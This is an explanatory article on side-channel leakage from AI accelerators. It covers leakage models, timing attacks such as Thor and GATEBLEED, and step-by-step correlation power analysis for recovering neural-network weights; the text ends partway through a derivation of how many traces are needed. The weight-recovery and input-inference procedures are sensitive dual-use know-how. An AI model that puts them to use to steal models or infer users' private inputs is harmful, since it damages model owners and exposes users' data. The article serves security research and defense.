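# Power and electromagnetic leakage from AI accelerators, and the masking and power-flattening defenses against it

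## What an AI accelerator computes and what an outsider can measure

An AI accelerator is a chip, or a block within one, that does the arithmetic of neural networks much faster than an ordinary processor. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Others include Google's tensor processing units and accelerator designs loaded onto FPGAs, which are chips whose circuitry the buyer can reconfigure. All of them draw a current that rises and falls with the work they do, and a changing current emits electromagnetic radiation. Someone who records the current or the radiation can learn about the computation without breaking any software protection. Security researchers call such a physical by-product a side channel, and they call a recording of it over a single run of the computation a trace.

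In the 1990s, cryptographers began using side channels to extract secret keys from smart cards and similar small devices, and most of the methods researchers now use against AI chips come from that work. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, point out that the secret is now much larger, since a cipher key has 128 or 256 bits and a neural network can have billions of parameters.

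### A neuron and its running total

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The basic unit of a layer is the neuron. Training gives it one weight per input and a constant, the bias. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and passes the total through an activation function:

$$y = f\Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

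The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network needs a nonlinear function like this between layers because two linear layers in a row can compute only what a single linear layer could.

Hardware usually builds the sum up in steps. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, write the step as

$$z_{i+1} = w_i \cdot x_i + z_i, \qquad z_0 = 0$$

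where $z$ is the partial sum, the running total after some of the products have gone in. One such step is a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. With weights 4, −1 and 2 and inputs 3, 2 and 5, the partial sums are 12, then 10, then 20. An eavesdropper cares about these intermediate values more than about the final output. If he knows the inputs and has already worked out the earlier weights, each new partial sum depends on exactly one number he doesn't know.

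In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, so the layer amounts to a matrix multiplication. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, slides a small block of weights (a kernel) across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A 3×3 kernel moving one pixel at a time over a 28×28 image has 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so each of its nine weights is multiplied 676 times per image. Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, multiply their inputs by three large weight matrices in every attention layer. All of these computations reduce to multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). According to Qaiss and colleagues, matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic and running time, and therefore largely determines what leaks.

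### Running many MACs at once

An accelerator is fast because it contains many copies of the MAC circuit. Each copy, with its registers, is a processing element. The standard arrangement is the systolic array, a grid in which the elements pass results directly to their neighbors. *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (2023) explains that passing partial results this way avoids a memory access after every operation.

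*SPMW* (2026), which proposes a way of programming such grids, describes the widely used "weight-stationary" layout. Each processing element holds one weight. The layer's inputs, called activations, move horizontally along the rows, and the partial sums, which start at zero, move vertically along the columns. Each element multiplies its weight by the incoming activation, adds the product to the partial sum from its neighbor, and passes on the activation and the new sum. A separate unit then applies the activation function to each column's final sum.

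Real weight matrices are much larger than the grid, so the chip processes them in tiles. *SystolicAttention* (2025) describes an N×N grid that takes N cycles to load its weights. Successive rows of inputs enter with a delay of 0 to N−1 cycles so that each activation meets the right partial sum. A small memory at the bottom of the grid adds the results of one tile to those of the next. Amazon's NeuronCore accelerators accumulate results in the same way.

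The main alternative is the output-stationary layout, in which each processing element keeps the partial sum for one output in its own register until the sum is complete (*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, 2023). The choice of layout matters to an eavesdropper because it determines which values follow one another in a register. In an output-stationary array, each partial sum overwrites the previous one for the same output, while in a weight-stationary array, a register holds the partial sum from the same stage of the calculation for one input after another.

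GPUs instead run threads in groups (on Nvidia's chips, "warps" of 32). Recent Nvidia GPUs also contain matrix units called Tensor Cores. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) examines one Tensor Core instruction that multiplies a 16×16 matrix of inputs by a 16×8 matrix of weights and adds the result to another 16×8 matrix, which takes 2,048 MACs. The registers outside the Tensor Core receive only finished sums, each of which can depend on up to 16 weights. It is unclear exactly how the Tensor Core forms the partial sums inside.

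Parallelism on this scale is the attacker's first big obstacle. A 128×128 array has 16,384 processing elements, and an outsider who is interested in one of them measures the combined activity of them all. Accelerators also run on a fixed schedule. Lee and colleagues note that they generally have no data-dependent branches, which removes most of the fine timing differences that attackers exploit in ordinary processors. But the fixed schedule should also make traces easier to align, at least for someone who knows it, because a given weight is used at about the same moment in every run. GPU traces are harder to align because the order in which warps execute can shift by a few clock cycles from one run to the next.

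### Number formats

The bits that move around the chip depend on how it writes its numbers. INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, with a scaling factor to relate them to the network's real values. FP16 and bfloat16 are 16-bit floating-point formats, which store a sign $s$, an exponent $e$ and a fraction $f$ and represent

$$(-1)^s \cdot 2^e \cdot (1.f)$$

FP16 has ten fraction bits and five exponent bits, while bfloat16 has seven fraction bits and eight exponent bits, so bfloat16 covers a far wider range in coarser steps. An attacker guessing a weight has 256 candidates to consider in INT8 and up to 65,536 in a 16-bit format.

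Floating-point formats also round, and the spacing between neighboring values widens as the numbers get bigger. Qaiss and colleagues report that FP16 values are 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) apart between 1 and 2, and 2⁻⁷ (about 0.008) apart between 8 and 16. If an FP16 partial sum is 8 and the next product is 0.003, the new partial sum is still 8. This rounding has little effect on the network, but an observer of that partial sum learns very little about the weight.

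Designers usually give partial sums more bits than their inputs. *The Case for Asymmetric Systolic Array Floorplanning* (2023) explains that a long chain of additions widens the range of the result, so an integer adder needs more than twice the input width to keep full accuracy. *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* pairs 8-bit operands with 18-bit partial sums, and *SPMW* uses 32-bit partial sums. When Horvath and colleagues ran a small Llama language model on an Nvidia RTX 4090, the card multiplied bfloat16 numbers and accumulated the products in 32-bit floating point. An attacker must get these widths and formats right to predict the bits that the register held.

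### Where the signal comes from and where to pick it up

A digital circuit represents bits as voltages, and changing a bit means moving a little charge. A clock cycle therefore draws more current when many bits change than when few do, and which bits change depends on the numbers being processed. There are four main places to observe this variation in current.

- **The supply line.** A measurement on the wires that feed the chip captures the total draw of everything on that supply, including parts that have nothing to do with the neural network. The capacitors on the circuit board also smooth out fast changes.
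- **Right above the chip.** A small electromagnetic probe in the near field can favor one region of the silicon over the rest. How easy this is depends on the packaging. The Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, leaves its silicon exposed. On an RTX 4090 the attacker would have to take off the heatsink, and Horvath and colleagues warn that the card may then overheat, shut down or suffer damage.
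- **At a distance.** An antenna picks up the waves that the chip radiates into the far field. A common estimate puts the start of the far field at $R = 2D^2/\lambda$, with $D$ the size of the radiating source and $\lambda$ the wavelength. For the 2.5 cm die of the RTX 4090, at a wavelength of about 12 cm, that gives roughly 1 cm, though Horvath and colleagues caution that the die may not be the part that radiates.
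- **Inside the chip.** On an FPGA that several customers share, one customer can build a voltage sensor out of ordinary logic. The usual design, a time-to-digital converter, tracks how far a pulse gets along a chain of gates in a fixed time. Gates slow down when the supply voltage sags, and the voltage sags when a neighboring circuit draws current.

Reception at a distance works much like AM radio. The chip's clock acts as the carrier wave, and circuit activity varies its strength. Horvath and colleagues observed data-dependent signals at 25 cm and placed their antenna as far as 100 cm away, behind a pane of glass. The GPU's memory radiated much more strongly than its processing cores, but they tuned to the cores because the core clock is closer to the arithmetic and seemed more likely to carry traces of individual weights. *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, describes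 ModelSpy, an attack that sought only the network's layout. It used emissions that follow the rhythm of memory access and worked from up to 6 m away. An attack's range is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of secret it sought.

### Three secrets

The **structure** (or architecture) of a network is its plan. A team at NC State that extracted it from a Google Edge TPU lists its components as the type of each layer, the number of nodes, the number and size of the filters, the stride and padding with which they move over the input, and the activation function. Companies often keep the structure secret, so it has some value to a thief in itself, but it is more valuable for what it lets the thief do next. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, point out that a product may run a well-known network with public weights, in which case anyone who identifies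 the structure can download a substitute. Xiao and colleagues stress that an attacker who wants to fool a model, say with stickers that make a car misread a stop sign, practices on a model of his own, which works better the more closely its structure matches the target's.

The **weights** are the product of training and the most valuable part of the model. A thief who has both the weights and the structure has an exact copy, and can run or sell it without paying for the data, computing or expertise. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) cites an estimate that training models such as GPT-4 costs more than $100 million. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody needs to steal them. A company that adapts an open model by a method such as LoRA, which trains a comparatively small set of extra weights, only has to protect that set, and a thief has correspondingly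 less work to do.

The **inputs** belong to the users and include medical images, security camera pictures and questions to a chatbot. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) argues that an attacker doesn't need to recover the data exactly if they can learn one private attribute of it. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about medical devices, where the class of an input (disease or no disease) is already personal health information.

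Every weight-extraction attack in the survey by Horváth and colleagues either recovers the model's structure first or assumes that the attacker knows it. The attacker also needs to know the inputs, because he has to calculate what each guess at a weight would have produced. He can record the same weights in use as often as he has access, but an attacker who wants the inputs may get only one recording of the run he cares about.

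### Four attackers

**The owner of an edge device**, meaning a camera, drone, vehicle or other product that runs its model locally, has the strongest position. Even if the manufacturer has hidden the weights from every software interface, the owner can open the case, measure at the supply line or over the die, and repeat the same computation for days. He can often buy a second, identical device to practice on. He also knows the inputs and may be able to choose them, which is an advantage. In one experiment, for example, Horváth and colleagues set three of every four inputs to zero so that each result depended on a single weight. With a language model, he can choose the words, but the model converts each word or fragment into a fixed list of numbers that he can't set individually. People who merely have the device within reach, like the hospital employee with a portable ultrasound machine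 whom Horváth and colleagues imagine, have many of the same advantages while their access lasts.

**A co-tenant** rents part of the same chip and has no physical access to it. On a shared FPGA, the co-tenant's sensor records the supply voltage from inside the chip. The co-tenant knows the victim's inputs only if he can send them himself, for instance because the victim runs a public service. So far, this attack has been shown mostly in the laboratory. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) acknowledges that Amazon's F1 and F2 cloud machines give each FPGA to a single customer, so an attacker can't share one with a victim there. Experiments of this kind also tend to assume that the sensor is synchronized with the victim, and to slow the victim's clock relative to the sensor. A remote attacker might instead use software that reports a chip's power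 use, but Qaiss and colleagues doubt that its resolution is high enough to recover weights.

**A person in the next room** has an antenna, perhaps in a backpack, and no contact with the machine. Xiao and colleagues describe an attacker who poses as maintenance staff and walks along the corridor outside an AI company's office. He neither knows nor chooses the inputs, and he doesn't initially know the model, the input size or the number of inputs that the GPU processes together. He can hope to recover the model's architecture. The far-field work on weights by Horvath and colleagues, by contrast, assumes that the attacker knows both the inputs and the architecture.

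**An insider in a data center** could be a technician, a contractor or the cloud provider. Insiders can reach the boards and their power supplies, and may be able to send queries like any other customer. Those with full control of the host computer may not need to measure anything, because, as Lee and colleagues observe, they can potentially read the data that the host sends to the accelerator. Side channels matter for insiders who can touch the machine but can't log in to it, or who are blocked by encryption. Measurement is difficult because server chips sit under heavy cooling, next to other machines that also radiate, and a busy service handles many users' requests in one batch. It is also uncertain how far the published results apply to data centers, because the GPU experiments by Horvath and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues used a Jetson board and consumer graphics cards, not data-center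 hardware.

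## Why power draw depends on the numbers being multiplied

Nearly every digital chip uses CMOS logic, in which transistors connect each internal wire either to the supply voltage (a 1) or to ground (a 0). The wire and the transistors it drives behave like a tiny capacitor. To raise the wire from 0 to 1, the supply has to charge this capacitor, which takes an energy of $CV^2$, where $C$ is the capacitance and $V$ the voltage. Half of that energy turns to heat straight away, and the other half does so when the wire falls back to 0. A wire that keeps its value costs almost nothing. Adding this up over the whole chip gives its dynamic power:

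$$P = \alpha C V^2 f$$

Here $C$ is the total capacitance, $f$ is the clock frequency, and $\alpha$ is the activity, the average fraction of the capacitance that charges in one clock cycle. The chip also draws static power because current leaks through its transistors even when nothing switches.

The chip's design fixes $C$, and $V$ and $f$ change slowly compared with a clock cycle. The activity can change every cycle because it depends on which wires change value, and therefore on the numbers in the calculation.

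### Counting flipped bits

For a single cycle, the energy drawn from the supply is

$$E = V^2 \sum_i C_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if wire $i$ rises from 0 to 1 in that cycle, and 0 otherwise. An outsider doesn't know the capacitance of millions of wires, so he simplifies. He picks one register, treats all its bits as equally expensive, and counts how many of them change. This count is the Hamming distance (HD) between the old value and the new one, and it leads to a prediction for the measurement $L$:

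$$L = a \cdot \mathrm{HD}(v_\text{old}, v_\text{new}) + b + \text{noise}$$

The factor $a$ depends on the chip and the measuring equipment, and $b$ covers activity unrelated to the value. Researchers call this kind of formula a leakage model. The formula counts falling bits as well as rising ones, although only a rising wire draws charge from the supply. This is a reasonable approximation because a register usually holds each bit together with its complement, so one of the two rises whenever the bit flips.

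Suppose an 8-bit accumulator holds a partial sum of 3 and the next input is 2. Two's complement, the standard way of writing signed integers, stores −n as 256 − n, so −1 becomes 11111111. Five possible weights have these effects:

| Weight | New partial sum | Bits (old value 00000011) | Bits flipped | Ones in the new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 11111111 | 6 | 8 |
| −1 | 1 | 00000001 | 1 | 1 |
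| 0 | 3 | 00000011 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 00000101 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 00000111 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose an 8-bit two's-complement accumulator holds 3, and the chip multiplies an input of 2 by a weight and adds the product. A weight of 1 flips two of the accumulator's bits and a weight of −2 flips six, so the accumulator draws more current when the weight is −2. Weights of −1 and 2 each flip one bit, so someone measuring the current can't distinguish them with this input. They can with an input of 4, because a weight of −1 then changes the sum from 3 to −1, which flips six bits, while a weight of 2 changes it to 11, which flips one.

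The number of flipped bits depends heavily on the number format. In a 32-bit integer accumulator, −1 is stored as 32 ones, so going from 3 to −1 flips 30 bits, while going from 3 to 5 flips only two. In FP16, the same steps flip seven and three bits. Integer partial sums that cross zero are therefore especially easy to spot. The array's layout also matters. The example applies to an output-stationary array. In a weight-stationary array, the old sum also depends on the unknown weight, so the attacker has to predict both the old and new sums from his guess.

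A simpler leakage model uses the Hamming weight, the number of ones in the new value. This equals the number of flipped bits if the register or bus returns to all zeros between values. Attackers also use the Hamming weight when they don't know what the register held before, but it can mislead them. In the table, weights 0 and 1 give sums with the same Hamming weight, although weight 0 flips no bits and weight 1 flips two.

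In *Hertzbleed*, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues measured the integer arithmetic units of Intel processors and found that power draw rose with both Hamming distance and Hamming weight, and that the two effects added up. The position of a 1 within the word also affected power draw, as expected if the capacitances $C_i$ are unequal.

A model of one register also leaves out the multiplier that feeds it. Signals reach the multiplier's internal gates at slightly different times, so a wire may flip several times before it settles. These extra flips, called glitches, depend on both operands in a way that a simple count of bits doesn't capture. On a GPU, the model also has to cover a group of threads that write their registers together.

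### How much the data matters on a GPU

A GPU's own power meter can detect the effect. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied pairs of 16,384×16,384 matrices on an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU. The card drew about 239 W when every element of a matrix had the same value and about 398 W, or 67% more, when the elements were random. With identical elements, the multipliers receive the same operands at each step, so few of their wires change. The difference was smaller on a 64-core AMD processor, which drew 158 W with identical elements and 188 W with random ones.

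The researchers then filled half of each matrix with zeros. When they finely interleaved the zeros with random numbers, the GPU drew as much power as it did for fully random matrices. When they replaced the random numbers with a single constant arranged in rows or columns, power dropped sharply. They concluded that energy use depended less on the values than on how they changed from one row or column to the next, which favors the Hamming-distance model.

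In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse repeated the exercise with number formats that AI software uses. Changing only the data changed an A100's power draw by up to 38%. The GPU drew less power when the matrices were sorted, were built from a small set of distinct values, or had elements that shared most of their bits. Widening the spread of values around zero made little difference, but shifting floating-point values to a larger average lowered the draw, presumably because more of them then had the same sign and exponent bits. The trends held on the newer H100. Lower Hamming weight tended to go with lower power across the experiments, but not consistently. Gregersen and colleagues present bit flips as a hypothesis they had not yet tested.

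Both teams changed entire matrices, sampled the power every 100 milliseconds, and averaged it over many repetitions. Changing a single weight in a trained network would have a far smaller effect. Still, these measurements show that on data-center GPUs, too, power draw depends on the numbers being multiplied.

### Shortcuts for zeros and other cheap operands

Ordinary logic leaks on its own, and the features designers add to save energy on particular values can make the leak larger or easier to interpret.

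The simplest is **zero gating**. A zero operand adds nothing to the partial sum, so the circuit can hold the multiplier's old inputs and withhold the clock pulse from the registers. This avoids switching in the multiplier, the accumulator and the local clock wiring. An observer who can isolate that processing element sees an unusually quiet cycle and learns that one of the operands was zero. Someone who knows the input wasn't zero can then infer that the weight was, while someone who knows the weights can learn which activations are zero. Since ReLU turns every negative total into zero, the pattern of zero activations carries information about the user's input.

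Without gating, zeros do not always reduce power draw, because wires that carry a random number, then a zero, then another random number still flip many bits. Gregersen and colleagues found that adding zeros to sorted floating-point matrices first raised the power draw, which peaked when 30–40% of the elements were zero. In their unsorted matrices, more zeros meant less power. Bhalachandra and colleagues saw no sign of zero gating in the A100's double-precision multiplications, where random values kept moving through the circuits even when the other operand was zero.

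**Zero skipping** goes further and omits the operation, which saves time as well as energy and can also save the memory access that would have fetched the other operand. The running time then depends on how many operands are zero, so an observer may not need to measure power. Sparse storage formats have a similar effect. They save memory and bandwidth by storing only the nonzero weights and their positions, but rows with more nonzero weights take longer to process, so the time each row takes reveals how many it contains. Structured sparsity avoids much of this leakage. Nvidia's version keeps at most two nonzero weights in every group of four, so the hardware does the same number of multiplications for every group, and the timing reveals little about where the zeros are. The remaining operands still affect the power draw.

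**Multiplier recoding** reduces the power needed to multiply by some nonzero weights. A simple 8-bit multiplier produces one row of bits for each bit of the weight and adds the eight rows. Booth recoding, a common alternative, rewrites the weight as four base-4 digits, each between −2 and 2, and so needs only four rows. A digit of zero produces an empty row. The weight 127 becomes (2, 0, 0, −1), because 2·64 − 1 = 127, and two of its rows are empty. The weight 85 becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), with no empty rows, and −1 becomes (0, 0, 0, −1), with three. An observer of the multiplier learns roughly how many nonzero digits the weight has, which narrows down the candidates. An attacker who predicts power from the Hamming weight would be wrong about this part of the circuit, because −1 has the highest possible Hamming weight but only one nonzero digit.

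Narrow number formats save energy because fewer wires switch and because a multiplier's size scales roughly with the square of the operand width. Each multiplication also leaks a weaker signal, but an attacker has fewer candidate values to test, since a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. It isn't obvious which effect matters more to the attacker, and it probably depends on how noisy the measurements are.

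**Dedicated matrix units** such as Tensor Cores avoid fetching a separate instruction for every MAC and moving every intermediate result through the main registers. More of the chip's activity is therefore arithmetic on the secret data, but individual MACs are hidden among thousands of simultaneous ones. Of the formats Gregersen and colleagues tried, FP16 on Tensor Cores drew the most power. A separate matrix unit's on-off pattern can also reveal when a program uses it.

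Published measurements of leakage from accelerators that exploit sparsity seem scarce. *Leaky Nets* (2021) tested a neural network that skips multiplications by zero, but on small embedded processors rather than accelerator chips. The timing distinguished zero pixels from nonzero ones well enough to recover handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images in which most pixels are black. The method didn't work for general images, which is unsurprising because few pixels in a photograph are exactly zero.

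### When the clock speed depends on the data

An attacker has to measure current, voltage or radiation to exploit the leaks described so far, except for the timing of skipped operations. But power management can turn differences in power into differences in running time, which software can measure without any instrument.

Modern processors raise their clock frequency when they have power to spare and lower it when they reach a limit, a technique called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling. At that limit, a higher activity $\alpha$ in the formula for dynamic power forces a lower frequency $f$ and voltage $V$. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this on an Intel i7-9700 by running the same shift instruction in a loop on all cores, with 16, 32 or 48 ones in the 64-bit source register. In every case the processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz, but it spent more time at the lower frequency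 when the register contained more ones, so the same instructions took longer to run.

Cryptographers have long protected keys by writing "constant-time" code, whose instructions and cycle counts don't depend on the secret. Hertzbleed gets around this protection because the cycles themselves become longer or shorter. But the processor adjusts its frequency according to its total power over millions of cycles, so a single different bit normally disappears in the average. To attack SIKE, an encryption scheme, Wang and colleagues crafted inputs that made the algorithm compute with zeros for the rest of the run if a particular key bit had the right value. The processor then drew less power and finished sooner. They recovered full keys over a network in 36 hours from Cloudflare's implementation and in 89 hours from Microsoft's.

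An ordinary neural network has no obvious equivalent. A single weight among millions has a negligible effect on average power, and a zero in one partial sum doesn't force the rest of the calculation to be zero. Hertzbleed also requires the processor to be near its power limit. For some instructions, Wang and colleagues had to run a second workload in the background to bring the processor close to that limit.

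GPUs can also reach their power limits during matrix multiplication. *FinGraV* (2024) reports that large, compute-heavy multiplications caused a GPU's firmware to lower its clock. In the experiment by Bhalachandra and colleagues, multiplying random matrices drew 398 W, just under the A100's rated limit of 400 W, and was about 4% slower than multiplying constant ones. Gregersen and colleagues chose a matrix size that didn't consistently throttle their A100, and their running times agreed to within microseconds. These results fit the idea that data affects a GPU's timing mainly when the card is at or near its power limit.

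Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found a much bigger timing difference while comparing two versions of their training software on an Nvidia B300. In a follow-up test, a call that bundled eight matrix multiplications took 31.1 milliseconds with normally distributed weights and 18.9 milliseconds (39% less) with all-zero weights. One large multiplication took 21% less time with zeros. A separate stress test showed that the B300 lowers its clock speed at its power limit, which Tao and colleagues consider a plausible explanation. But they timed only five calls per setting and recorded neither power nor clock speed, so the cause is unconfirmed. Even if this explanation is correct, an observer would learn something about the matrix as a whole, such as whether it is mostly zeros, but not the individual weights.

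### Thor: finding zero weights by timing

In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found that Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix unit in the cores of recent Xeon server processors, multiplies faster when more of its operands are zero. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took 54,005 cycles on average when none of the operands were zero, 45,953 when half were, and 38,747 when all were. The difference remained when they fixed the processor's frequency, so it isn't caused by the frequency changes that Hertzbleed exploits.

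Their attack uses this difference to find out which weights of a hidden layer are zero. The attacker sends inputs to a service that runs the model, and he measures only how long it takes to respond. He proceeds as follows:

1. He generates a random pattern of zeros and nonzeros for the 64 inputs, along with its complement, in which every zero becomes nonzero and vice versa.
2. He times both. A nonzero input lengthens the calculation only if its weight is also nonzero, so the slower pattern probably has more nonzero inputs in the places where the weights are nonzero.
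3. If the two times differ by more than a threshold, he keeps the slower pattern. For each of the 64 positions, he counts how often the patterns he keeps have a nonzero there and how often they have a zero.
4. At the end, he compares the two counts. A position with a zero weight doesn't affect the timing, so its counts come out about equal. A position with a nonzero weight has clearly more nonzeros.

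The attack classified 60% of the 64 weights correctly after five minutes and all of them after 50 minutes. That is about 77 bits per hour, compared with 10.5 for Hertzbleed. The attack doesn't need the model's output, so hiding or rounding the model's confidence scores doesn't help.

The result is still far from enough to steal a model. The attacker learns which weights are zero but not the values of the rest, and the demonstration used a single-layer network. At the same rate, locating the zeros among a million weights would take about a year and a half. In a deeper network, the attacker also couldn't directly choose the inputs to later layers.

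The cause of the timing difference is also uncertain. Dizani and colleagues suggest something like zero skipping. But they could measure the difference clearly only when AMX had been idle for a while, and ordinary zero skipping should also save time when the unit is busy. They also found that AMX seems to run on its own clock, which speeds up in steps, and that the time it takes to reach full speed depends on the operands.

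### GATEBLEED: a unit that needs time to wake up

Lowering the clock does little to reduce static power. A chip can reduce it by cutting off the supply to an idle unit, which engineers call power gating. The unit then needs time to power back up when a program next uses it. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that AMX powers down in stages. A single multiplication instruction took about 50, 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles, depending on how long AMX had been idle. Over the same stages, the processor's total power fell from 142.1 W to 138.5 W.

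Changing the operand values, fixing the clock frequency, or changing the processor's power limit made no difference to these five stages. GATEBLEED therefore reveals whether a program has recently used the matrix unit, unlike Hertzbleed or Thor. This leaks private information when the program's use of the unit depends on a secret. In the local version of the attack, the attacker runs a program on the same processor core as the victim and times one of his own AMX multiplications. If it is fast, the victim used AMX a moment ago.

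Some neural networks do different amounts of work for different inputs. A mixture-of-experts model sends each word or word fragment to a few of its subnetworks, called experts. Kalyanapu and colleagues built a small one with two experts, one with 24 layers and the other with fewer. They could identify which expert had run with 100% accuracy when the two differed by at least eight layers. Accuracy fell to 82% at a difference of four layers and to 46%, no better than guessing, at two. This method would have difficulty telling experts apart in the many widely used models whose experts are equal in size.

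An early-exit model stops partway through when it is already confident of its answer. The attack detected these exits with 99.72% accuracy in a small image classifier, even though the early-exit and full paths took essentially the same total time. Models tend to be more confident about examples they saw in training, so an early exit suggests that the input was in the training data. With a 24-layer Transformer that could stop after layer 12, Kalyanapu and colleagues correctly judged 81% of the time whether an input came from the training set. Guessing would be right about half the time if the two kinds of input were equally common.

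These experiments used small models that the researchers built themselves, and the local attack requires a shared core, but the delay is unusually easy to measure. Waking the AVX-512 vector unit in similar processors takes only about 150 cycles, which the ordinary timing variation of a busy network easily hides, while a delay of 20,000 cycles can still be detected. Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released firmware that blocks the variants with the longest delays. Keeping AMX awake all the time removes the wake-up delay and, according to Dizani and colleagues, also protects against Thor, but it increases power use by up to about 12%.

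## Recovering one weight from many noisy measurements

One weight affects an accelerator's current for about a clock cycle at a time, and by much less than the current varies for other reasons. A recording of one run therefore reveals almost nothing about the weight. But an attacker can record thousands of runs with different inputs and check which candidate weight best explains how the measurements vary.

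### From cipher keys to weights

*Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) introduced the basic method and used it to extract DES keys from smart cards. In each round of DES, eight lookup tables take six key bits each, so an attacker can work on six bits at a time, with only 64 possibilities to try. The attacker records a power trace for each of many encryptions and picks one bit that the card computes from those six key bits. For each guess, he predicts that bit for every trace, groups the traces by whether the predicted bit is 1 or 0, and subtracts one group's average from the other's.

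If the guess is wrong, the piles are close to random and the difference between them shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of traces. A correct guess separates the traces by the bit's actual value, so a spike remains in the difference at the moment the card handles that bit. In one measurement the spike was about 40 microamperes, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that point, but it was clear after 10,000 traces. Trying the eight pieces separately takes 8 × 64 = 512 guesses, compared with 2⁴⁸ for all 48 bits together. Kocher and colleagues reported extracting keys from almost 50 products with power analysis.

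Sorting by one bit wastes information, because the other bits in the same register also draw current. In *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (2004), Brier, Clavier and Olivier therefore predicted the number of flipped bits in the whole word and correlated it with the measured power. The correlation coefficient ρ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. This method, called correlation power analysis (CPA), is the standard way to attack the weights of a neural network.

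### CPA on a multiply-accumulate

Against a single MAC whose inputs the attacker knows, the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs the network on many different inputs and records a trace for each.
2. He lists the candidate weights, of which there are 256 if the weights have 8 bits.
3. For every candidate $w$ and every run $i$, he calculates the new partial sum and counts how many accumulator bits would flip. This gives a predicted leakage $H_{i,w}$.
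4. He correlates each candidate's predictions with the measurements $L_i$:

$$\rho(w) = \frac{\sum_i (L_i - \bar L)(H_{i,w} - \bar H_w)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (L_i - \bar L)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (H_{i,w} - \bar H_w)^2}}$$

5. He repeats this at each point in time where the MAC might take place, and keeps the candidate with the largest correlation, ignoring the sign.
6. He uses the recovered weight to calculate the partial sum in every run, and starts again with the next weight.

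In this example, an 8-bit accumulator holds 3 and the true weight is −1. The table shows the predicted number of flipped bits for three candidate weights and five inputs, and its last row contains invented noisy readings.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Correlation with readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 0.96 |
| Weight 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.04 |
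| Weight 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.51 |
| Reading | 11.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 17.0 | |

The attacker doesn't need to know how many microamperes a flipped bit draws or what else the chip is doing, because correlation ignores constant offsets and scale factors. Weight 2 scores 0.51 even though it is wrong. Part of that score is noise, which more traces would average out. The rest would remain even with more traces of the same inputs, because the predictions for 2 and −1 on these five inputs have a correlation of 0.35.

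Recovering the weights one at a time keeps the work manageable. A neuron with 100 weights of 8 bits takes 100 × 256 = 25,600 guesses, while guessing all the weights together would take 256¹⁰⁰. But a wrong weight makes the attacker's partial sums wrong at every later step.

### Wrong candidates that look right

Wrong guesses that make similar predictions to the correct one were already a problem in attacks on ciphers. Brier and colleagues give an example from DES in which a wrong key guess predicts the chosen bit correctly for 56 of the 64 possible inputs. Such a guess produces its own spike, called a ghost peak. Cipher designers try to make the output change unpredictably when the key changes, but multiplying by similar weights gives similar products.

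*SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* shows the problem in a simulated 3×3 systolic array. When the true weight was 23, the candidates 46, 92 and 184 scored almost the same as 23. Each is double the one before, and doubling a binary number shifts its bits one place to the left, so the same number of bits flips for all four if the accumulator starts at zero. The attack then yields a short list of candidates, which the attacker has to narrow down by other means.

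The first MAC of a neuron can also be hard to attack if the chip loads the next input in the same clock cycle. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, built a simple accelerator on an FPGA, with 8-bit weights and 32-bit accumulators, and measured the power of the whole chip. Even with a single processing element and 100,000 traces, the correct candidate for the first weight didn't rank first, because loading the next input affected the power more than the accumulator did. They then attacked the moment when the second partial sum replaces the first, guessing both weights together. This meant testing 65,536 pairs, but the correct pair ranked first, and an attacker can guess the later weights one at a time.

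### How many traces it takes

Suppose the right candidate's true correlation is ρ and a wrong candidate's is zero. With $n$ traces, each estimated correlation has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the difference between two of them has an error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$, if the errors are independent. For the right candidate to beat the wrong one with 99.99% probability, ρ has to be 3.72 times that error. Solving for $n$ gives

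$$n \approx \frac{2 \cdot 3.72^2}{\rho^2} \approx \frac{28}{\rho^2}$$

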